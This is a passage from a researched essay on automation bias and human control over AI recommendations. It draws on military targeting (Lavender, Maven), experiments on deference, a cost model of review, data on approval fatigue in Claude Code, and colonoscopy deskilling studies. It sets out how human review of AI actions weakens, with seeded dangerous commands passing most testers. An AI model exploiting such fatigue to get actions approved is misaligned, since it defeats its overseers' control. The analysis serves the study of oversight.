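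After the Vincennes inquiry, the Pentagon planned to modify the displays of critical information and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

Both accidents resemble a nuclear alert more than the student experiment does, because crews had minutes to decide whether radar contacts were attacking their side. The Vincennes case also shows why general distrust of machines is a poor safeguard. Although overriding a false report of an attack prevents a disaster, overriding a correct report that nothing is wrong can cause one.

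### Experiments on military decisions

Accident reports cover only the cases that went wrong, so they cannot show how often people defer. To measure this, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023; journal version 2024). After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their first answer. The researchers described the adviser either as thoroughly tested and trained or as still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

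People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer after the AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among beginners, who have learned enough about AI to be impressed by it but don't yet recognise its limits.

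These reliance rates count changes after both good and bad advice, so a drop from 25 to 16 per cent could reflect better judgement or stubbornness. Another result favours better judgement. Among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI were more likely to accept its corrections and reject its mistakes, and the share of good changes rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

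Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. The main comparison included only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture showed enough to check the answer.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
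|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change after correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The last row shows what the paper calls algorithm aversion. The paper concludes that this was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

That conclusion depends on which rounds the percentages count. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so the expected number of easier rounds with an AI is about 524 for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians. The actual totals are so close to these that they must include almost every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the advice was right or agreed with the person's first answer. Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice. In that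 half, the paper's statistical model estimates that cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

The bigger problem with the last row is that it probably includes many people whose answer was already right and who had no reason to change it when the advice agreed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that some people may have kept an answer out of confidence rather than distrust. The 44 per cent is therefore weak evidence that aversion is the larger danger.

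The difference between the groups is better supported, though its cause is unclear. Cadets study military technology and the responsible use of AI, which may have made them less inclined to defer to it. They were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft during practice. The civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so they had more reason to take advice. The difference in deference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI familiar to millions.

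The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin see this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A manufacturer's false assurance could have the same effect on an officer.

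The best evidence for aversion to machine recommendations comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. They found no evidence of automation bias.

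Shereshevsky argues that lawyers and ethicists have repeated the claim about rubber-stamping so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without anyone having tested it in war. The criticism is justified, and the study is large and unusually realistic. But a difference in approval rates shows which source people prefer and doesn't measure whether they notice errors. Soldiers might approve fewer strikes when a machine recommends them and still approve most of the mistaken ones. They might also take more care in a study than on a night shift. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

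According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, explanatory features led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the machine's advice. But detailed explanations that make people more willing to accept good recommendations may also make them more willing to accept bad ones. To find out, researchers would have to give participants detailed explanations of wrong recommendations and count how many they refuse.

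In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers short films of a person carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone towards a friendly soldier. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had labels of the kind that object-recognition software produces, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy significantly affected how often the trainees decided correctly, though the researchers could have missed a modest effect with so few participants.

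In Yan's experiment, generative AI with planted mistakes misled trainee teachers. Even those who had chosen a plan beforehand did worse than people with no AI. The trainees were still learning the job, however, and experienced staff might resist bad advice better.

### Why the results differ

How much people defer to a machine depends largely on whether they can see the answer for themselves. The Australian trainees could see the person with the rifle or the camera, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. The West Point cadets studied the aircraft and gave an answer before they saw any advice. Skitka's students could see the gauges too, but the joystick took up most of their attention. The trainee teachers had no instrument to consult and had to judge whether a plausible plan was a good one. A head of government is closer to the teachers in this respect, because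 nobody can directly see an epidemic's growth rate or a missile on the other side of the world.

High stakes, by contrast, seem to reduce deference to machines. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on the software when many civilians might die, and they too were judging information they could not verify firsthand. Their reluctance is the strongest experimental reason to doubt that a president would approve a nuclear launch just because a machine recommended it.

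This is a weaker reason to expect resistance in a pandemic. In the targeting scenarios the machine recommended killing people, so hesitation felt like the careful choice. Closing airports is meant to protect people, so a minister who hesitates over a recommendation to close them may look reckless. The same could be true of a recommendation to raise the alert level of nuclear forces, which an officer might see as a precaution even though an adversary could see it as preparation for war. None of the experiments above compared recommendations to act with recommendations to hold back when the stakes were equal.

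Training and skill also matter, but the experiments do not separate their effects well. The cadets had more of both than the civilians, and knew more about AI. Skitka's training experiment isolated the effect of instruction, which reduced only errors of commission. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin could not test errors of omission, because their participants never had to notice a problem without a prompt. Training that makes officers better at rejecting bad advice may therefore do little to help them notice a problem when the system gives no warning.

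A machine's record of accuracy may matter most. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had no long run of good advice to make them complacent. Skitka's aid was right about nine times in ten, and her students followed most of its wrong instructions. The two tasks differ in too many ways to prove that the record made the difference, but the results fit the review. They also support the second step of the erosion argument, because they suggest that people will catch fewer errors as the systems improve.

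### What years of use might change

The survey at West Point took a median of 12 minutes, the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of film, and Skitka's students flew for a little over an hour. The claim about erosion concerns officials who, over years, have seen thousands of recommendations, almost all of them right. No participant in these experiments had that experience with the system being tested.

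Deference could grow a great deal over a decade of use if people stop opening the underlying data and new colleagues arrive who have never worked without the system. It could also shrink if one famous mistake makes a whole agency suspicious for years, or if experienced users learn where the software tends to fail. Short experiments cannot show which of these will happen. Nor can a comparison between cadets and civilians, because it does not test whether the cadets' advantage would last through ten years of accurate advice.

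Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recommend repeating their experiment with mid-career and senior officers. That would help, but older officers differ from cadets in many ways besides time spent with AI. A stronger study would follow the same people for years and periodically test them with deliberately planted errors. It would need a comparison group that does the same work without the system, which few ministries would maintain just for research.

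### When checking is worth the cost

Reviewers may also check less for a reason that has nothing to do with bias. Suppose that a share e of recommendations is wrong, that a check catches a wrong one with probability d, that each wrong approval causes a loss L, and that a check costs c. A check then prevents an average loss of e × d × L, so checking pays when

e × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes one hour and a wrong approval takes 100 hours to correct. If 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong and a check catches 80 per cent of those, each check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 hours. If the developers then reduce the error rate to 0.1 per cent, each one-hour check saves less than five minutes on average, so a reviewer who stops checking is making good use of the office's time.

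The calculation goes wrong when the reviewer applies one error rate to both routine and unfamiliar cases. In a hypothetical agency, the software's error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent in routine cases over several years but stays at 30 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Because reviewers see almost nothing but correct routine recommendations, they check less carefully, and the share of errors they catch falls from 80 to 5 per cent. This happens in unfamiliar cases too, because reviewers cannot tell at a glance which cases those are. The share of cases that end in a wrong approval is e × (1 − d), where e is the software's error rate and d is the share of errors that reviewers catch.

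| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations, routine cases | 10% | 0.1% |
| Wrong recommendations, unfamiliar cases | 30% | 30% |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 5% |
| Wrong approvals, routine cases | 2% | 0.095% |
| Wrong approvals, unfamiliar cases | 6% | 28.5% |

Suppose 100 of the agency's 10,000 cases a year are unfamiliar. Total wrong approvals fall from 204 to about 38, so an auditor who counts mistakes will report a large improvement. But wrong approvals among the unfamiliar cases rise from 6 to between 28 and 29.

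The agency loses 22.5 percentage points on unfamiliar cases and gains 1.905 points on the rest. If u is the share of unfamiliar cases, the overall average worsens only when 22.5u is greater than 1.905(1 − u), which happens when u exceeds about 8 per cent. Few offices see so many unfamiliar cases, so their statistics can improve while human control erodes.

But errors in unfamiliar cases may do far more damage. If each does 100 times as much damage as a routine error, the agency is worse off once unfamiliar cases make up more than about 1 in 1,200. With 100 such cases in 10,000, total damage rises to about three and a half times what it was, even though the number of mistakes falls by four fifths.

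All the harm in this example comes from the falling catch rate. If reviewers still caught 80 per cent of errors, wrong approvals would drop to 0.02 per cent in routine cases and stay at 6 per cent in unfamiliar ones, and the better software would be a pure gain. The assumed fall to 5 per cent is pessimistic. Skitka's students, who were busy and had an accurate aid, still refused about 35 per cent of its wrong instructions. At that rate, wrong approvals in unfamiliar cases would rise to 19.5 per cent, and the turning point would move from 1 case in 1,200 to about 1 in 700. The conclusion would still hold, but it depends on catch rates that nobody has measured after years of use.

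The formula also leaves out the harm that checking can do when a reviewer overrules a correct recommendation. The more accurate the software, the more correct recommendations there are to overrule. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors but also rejects 1 per cent of correct recommendations. In routine cases with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the reviewer would reject about 12 good recommendations for every bad one. Unless a wrong approval is at least 12 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, the agency would do better without the check, even if it took no time or money. In unfamiliar cases, where 30 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the same reviewer would stop about 34 bad recommendations for every good one rejected. The agency therefore needs a way to recognise unfamiliar cases in advance so that it can check them more closely than routine ones.

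When L is a nuclear war, even a tiny chance of catching an error justifies almost any amount of checking, so a president has every reason to ask questions. But the questions may achieve little if all the available evidence has passed through the same system, because d can then be close to zero. The people who could have caught the error earlier have less reason to check. A reviewer who expects blame for an override will count that blame as part of c. A duty officer who clears dozens of alerts in a shift does not know which of them will lead to a decision by the head of government, so each one looks like a routine case with a small L.

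## Too many decisions in too little time

A duty officer who fully intends to check every alert may not have time to do it. Software can produce more recommendations whenever it gets more computing power, but an office can review more of them only by finding more people or spending less time on each. If R reviewers each work H hours a day on N recommendations, the average time per recommendation, in seconds, is

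R × H × 3,600 ÷ N

Two reviewers on eight-hour shifts have 57,600 seconds between them, assuming they take no breaks and do no other work.

| Recommendations a day | Time for each with two reviewers | Reviewers needed for ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 10 minutes | 2 |
| 1,000 | 57.6 seconds | 21 |
| 3,000 | 19.2 seconds | 63 |

Reviewers can give some recommendations more time than others. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 recommendations concern unfamiliar cases and the reviewers can tell which. They can spend half an hour on each of those and still have 40 seconds for each of the other 990. That may be sensible, but if the software picks out the 10, reviewers will not look closely at the cases it wrongly classifies as routine.

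The problem is worse with AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than its user can meaningfully review them.

Numbers like these are a problem for the staff below a head of government, and military targeting is the closest real example.

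### Lavender in Gaza

+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), an investigation with Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described a program called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked some 37,000 people as suspects. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them.

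One senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check can reveal that the software marked a woman by mistake, but not that it marked a male civil defence worker or a man using a phone that once belonged to a militant. If the error rate in the sample held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants.

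The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told the Guardian that they used no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. A longer explanation by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, calls the media claims "completely false".

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, based on more than a dozen sources familiar with the army's systems, supports parts of both accounts.

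| | Officers and others who spoke to reporters | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | A score for how likely a person is to be a militant | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
| Evidence needed besides Lavender | Two pieces of human-derived intelligence, cut to one early in the war and sometimes to none | An independent examination by an analyst |
| Time per target | About 20 seconds, according to one officer; three minutes to five hours, according to the Post | No figure in either statement |
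| Who approves | A person, sometimes only as a "rubber stamp" | An intelligence officer approves the target and a commander decides on the strike |

Both sides therefore agree that the army used Lavender and that people approved the targets. They disagree about whether those people exercised any judgement.

Citing the Post's investigation, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. The Post's figures are a good reason to doubt that 20 seconds was the norm. But one of the Post's sources said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, so some units may have worked as the officer described. Records of how long each approval took and how many targets analysts refused would settle much of this, but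 the army has not published any.

If the 20-second checks did happen, a shortage of time does not fully explain them. The officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, and even six dozen such checks would have taken him only 24 minutes. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock. If each had done nothing but vet names for eight hours a day, they could have given each of the 37,000 names an hour in about 15 days. They had other work, but the army could probably still have spent more than 20 seconds on each name. The officer said that staff had checked more carefully at first and stopped once the system was mostly "getting it right". Another officer said that a junior militant was not worth the time. Both explanations suggest the growing reliance that the erosion argument describes more than a simple lack of time.

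The IDF's main safeguard is that several people must approve a strike. But the Post reports that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. They could not have known which recommendations needed a closer look.

### The Maven Smart System

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines data from many sensors and helps staff find targets and choose weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that about 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. This comparison of output does not show whether 20 people catch as many mistakes as 2,000.

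Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes the same study's goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. At that rate, 20 people doing nothing else would have 72 seconds of combined working time for each decision, compared with two hours for 2,000 people. A commander who reviewed every decision personally would have 3.6 seconds for each. Many tactical decisions are minor, and the rate was a goal rather than a result, but a commander could reach it only by leaving most of the judgement to others or to the software.

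Maven's largest test so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States went to war with Iran. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within a week. By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to US Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said that AI tools had cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any system.

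Maven's role in the strikes is less well documented than the strikes themselves. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says Maven helped make possible ten times as many strikes on the first day as forces could have managed without it. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, and Al-Monitor (2026) presents its central role in the pace of the strikes as an assumption.

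The number of strikes is also weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed them. Defense One (2026) describes the usual process: intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a "no strike" list of buildings such as schools, specialists match targets to weapons, and a lawyer advises the commander. Staff may have examined many of the first day's targets long before the war. Later targets, which Al-Monitor puts at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, are more likely to include new ones. Even so, 63 reviewers on eight-hour shifts could spend an hour on each of 500 targets, and a large headquarters could supply that many reviewers. The number of people who did this work is not public.

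Outsiders can tell little about how the war's best-known error happened. On the first day, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Klare cites a New York Times report that US investigators had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish whether software proposed the target, whether the school was on a no-strike list, or whether a reviewer with more time would have noticed the mistake.

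### When every strike is lawful

Even with careful review of each target, software could lead armed forces to carry out many more lawful strikes, a problem identified by two Israeli legal scholars, Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany. The law of war permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but does not require them to. They have left many alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find or reach them all. Software removes part of that practical limit by identifying targets faster. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system generates 50 a day. A force that attacked all of the system's targets would carry out about 180 times as many strikes without breaking any rule.

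Even if each approval were a real judgement, human control over the campaign could still erode. An officer decides whether one building is a lawful target, but nobody has to decide whether to destroy thousands more buildings than in the previous war. That question hardly arose when analysts could find only 100 targets.

Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical, but some of the testimony about Lavender supports it. Officers told +972 Magazine that commanders kept shouting for more targets and that on days without enough of them, the army lowered the score needed for an attack. In The Guardian's *The machine did it coldly* (2024), one officer said of attacks that did not go ahead, "You have another 36,000 waiting."

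According to the same testimony, the army first decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target, whatever their rank, and then turned to Lavender because its staff could not find so many people by hand. Without the software, it might have carried out fewer strikes or chosen targets with even less information. Shereshevsky leaves open whether states in such conflicts would be less destructive without these systems.

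The argument applies to decisions made up of many small actions, so it has little bearing on a single order to launch nuclear weapons. In a pandemic, software that assessed every district each morning might find fifty that met the legal threshold for restrictions, when epidemiologists previously had time to examine only two. Each order could be justified on its own, even if together they shut down half the country. A minister could prevent that by reviewing their combined effect as a separate decision.

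### Approval fatigue in software work

The effect of asking people to make too many decisions has been measured better in software development than in war. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many such requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

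According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. This alone does not prove fatigue, since most of the commands are harmless. To test whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command (a seeded error). Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

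An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers caught 6, or about 5 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of the commands it blocked. The testers therefore did worse on the commands where human review was most needed, although the sample of missed commands is small.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. Those who had answered 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared may have been clicking through quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent is so low that the testers would probably look unreliable even after correction for these problems.

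A more hopeful figure in the same article is that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole piece of work. Many of these rejections may reflect a preference for another approach, but they show that people do not approve everything the software proposes. A proposal to close a country's airports is more like one of these plans, whereas a watch officer's alerts are more like the repeated requests for approval that users get during the day.

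Data on long-term users point in two directions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

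The company's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop. If so, growing reliance need not mean less control. This is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions would happen anyway, because someone who approves every step can refuse the next one and rarely needs to interrupt. Users also interrupt for many reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

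The study did not follow a fixed group of people, and anyone who reached 750 sessions within its roughly five months was an unusually heavy user. It also did not measure how many serious mistakes users missed, so it cannot show whether their supervision got better or worse.

Stepping in after a system has acted works well when a person can undo the damage. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. But a nuclear launch is irreversible, and so are many effects of closing borders too late. For such decisions, stepping in afterwards offers little protection.

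### The speed spiral and the case for faster analysis

If short reviews cause so much trouble, an institution could use the time its software saves to check more carefully. The IDF makes this argument when it says that its tools let personnel focus on assessment, verification and decision-making. Whether it works depends on what else changes. Suppose one reviewer must deal with n recommendations before a deadline T minutes away, and the analysis takes a minutes. The review time for each recommendation is

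(T − a) ÷ n

| Invented example | Deadline | Analysis | Recommendations | Review time for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 1 | 20 minutes |
| The software speeds up the analysis | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 | 55 minutes |
| It also produces more recommendations | 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 | 5.5 minutes |
| A rival's speed shortens the deadline instead | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 | 10 minutes |

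In Gaza, the increase in recommendations seems to have used up the time that AI saved. A former military leader told the Post that the tools compressed a week's work into 30 minutes, which for a 40-hour week is 80 times as fast. A retired Israeli chief of staff said that target production rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, or about 730 times as many. The two men may have been describing different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but such growth would leave less time per target than before. The increase was partly intentional, as the commander who promoted the technology had written a book arguing that AI would "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in producing targets.

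The last row of the table shows how competition can repeatedly shorten decision times. In a fight, the side that acts first often gains an advantage, so each side's deadline depends on how fast the other can act. If one side halves its decision time, the other has to follow or risk reacting too late. Once both have done so, neither is ahead, both have less time for review, and either can get ahead again by cutting review further. Even a mistaken fear that a rival has become faster can have the same effect.

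Al-Monitor reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, describes a "have, have-not world" in which finding and striking a target in seconds instead of hours makes an adversary obsolete. The US Secretary of War has called for adopting AI at "wartime speed", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Kahn and colleagues write that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with systems that shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. This is good evidence that armed forces want speed and that rivalry is one reason, but it does not show that any of them has shortened human review because a rival did.

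Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds may be enough to stop an obvious mistake, but the Israeli officer said that even 20 seconds added nothing. A national rule would also bind only one side, so commanders would want to waive it whenever they thought the enemy was faster.

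The case for faster analysis is strongest when the deadline depends on a natural process and the number of decisions stays the same. A health ministry's software does not change how fast a virus spreads. If an estimate that used to arrive on Thursday now arrives on Monday, the minister has three more days to question it, unless her office uses them to produce more recommendations. Most climate decisions leave even more time. Nuclear warning is a mixed case. A missile's flight time does not depend on the defender's software, so faster analysis could give a president extra minutes to think. But if each side fears that the other could destroy its forces before it responds, both have a reason to act sooner instead.

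## Loss of the skill to judge without the machine

Extra time helps only if people know how to use it. On the careful morning in the invented case, the ministry's epidemiologists were able to rerun the estimate without the duplicate sewage files because they still knew how to make such an estimate. They might not have managed it after years of reading the software's estimates instead of making their own. Losing the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over is called deskilling.

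### The ironies of automation

The classic account of the problem comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The routine work given to the machine is also what kept the operator competent. The operator then takes over only when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than an ordinary shift. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one".

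One thing operators lose is general knowledge of how the process behaves. Bainbridge argued that people recall such knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they acquire it by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening now and understanding what it means, and this takes time to build. In plants that people ran by hand, operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to step in for an automated system has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

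Watching the system closely in the meantime is not a reliable solution, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Bainbridge noted that making them keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. She also saw a deeper problem in asking a person to confirm that a computer is deciding well when the organisation installed it because it makes that decision better than people do.

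People can sometimes judge a result without being able to produce it. The minister never knew how to model an epidemic, but she still asked the right question about the data. She relied on people who could do the work by hand to answer it.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

Aviation is a good test of whether people keep skills they hand over to machines, because pilots leave much of the flying to automation but must be ready to take over. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with and without the automatic systems. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer turned off.

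The pilots had more trouble with the mental work. Without the computer that tracks the aircraft's position and works out the next step, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing without a significant navigational error. All of them had trained thoroughly in this kind of navigation but no longer practised it. Casner told the news service Inside Science that keeping the picture of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

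The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter was faulty, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. An official with a suspect recommendation must similarly notice that something is off, find another source and work out which one is right. The pilots nearly always noticed the problem but often failed to check another source.

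The study had only sixteen volunteers, and it cannot show that automation caused their weaknesses because it had no earlier measurements or comparison group. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues discuss makes it more plausible that disuse caused them. Pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill but became significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing their position and recognising abnormal situations. The work of a warning officer or an epidemic modeller consists almost entirely of such mental tasks.

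### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most discussed field evidence on AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software ran only on some days, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

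The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
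| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

After the software arrived, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas without its help fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). With the software, the share was also lower than before it arrived, but that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

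This was an observational study, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. The increase in workload is a harder problem. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long they spent looking.

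Other results from the same study also raise doubts about skill loss. The number of advanced adenomas, the most important kind, found per examination did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises the published criticism, says genuine skill loss is hard to reconcile with the lack of a significant fall in such secondary measures. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those centres had simply had an unusually good autumn.

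Two other studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI and 27.2 per cent after it. Inexperienced doctors found more while they had the AI, and after its removal their results were not clearly different from those at the start. But the estimate for experienced doctors is imprecise and is consistent with a fall to about 23 per cent. Those doctors had also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have come to rely on it.

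Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect wears off once the AI is gone. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed a hospital that had AI in half of its examination units for three years. Detection in the procedures without AI did not decline. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. On the evidence of these three studies, deskilling in colonoscopy is possible but unproven.

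### Lost ability or lost effort

The doctors in Poland probably still knew how to recognise an adenoma, since they had on average more than 27 years of experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

Experiments on reasoning found a similar effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online volunteers a series of problems. Some volunteers had a chatbot, which the researchers took away without warning for the last three problems. In the better controlled of two experiments with fractions, people who had used the chatbot solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. In a reading test, the figures were 76 and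 89 per cent.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short a time for people to forget how to do fractions. The researchers paid everyone the same whatever they answered, and in two of the three experiments the people who had lost the chatbot were significantly more likely to skip problems. People who said they mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final fraction problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had it. The volunteers chose how to use the chatbot, so the hints may not explain the difference, but the groups had scored about equally on a test beforehand.

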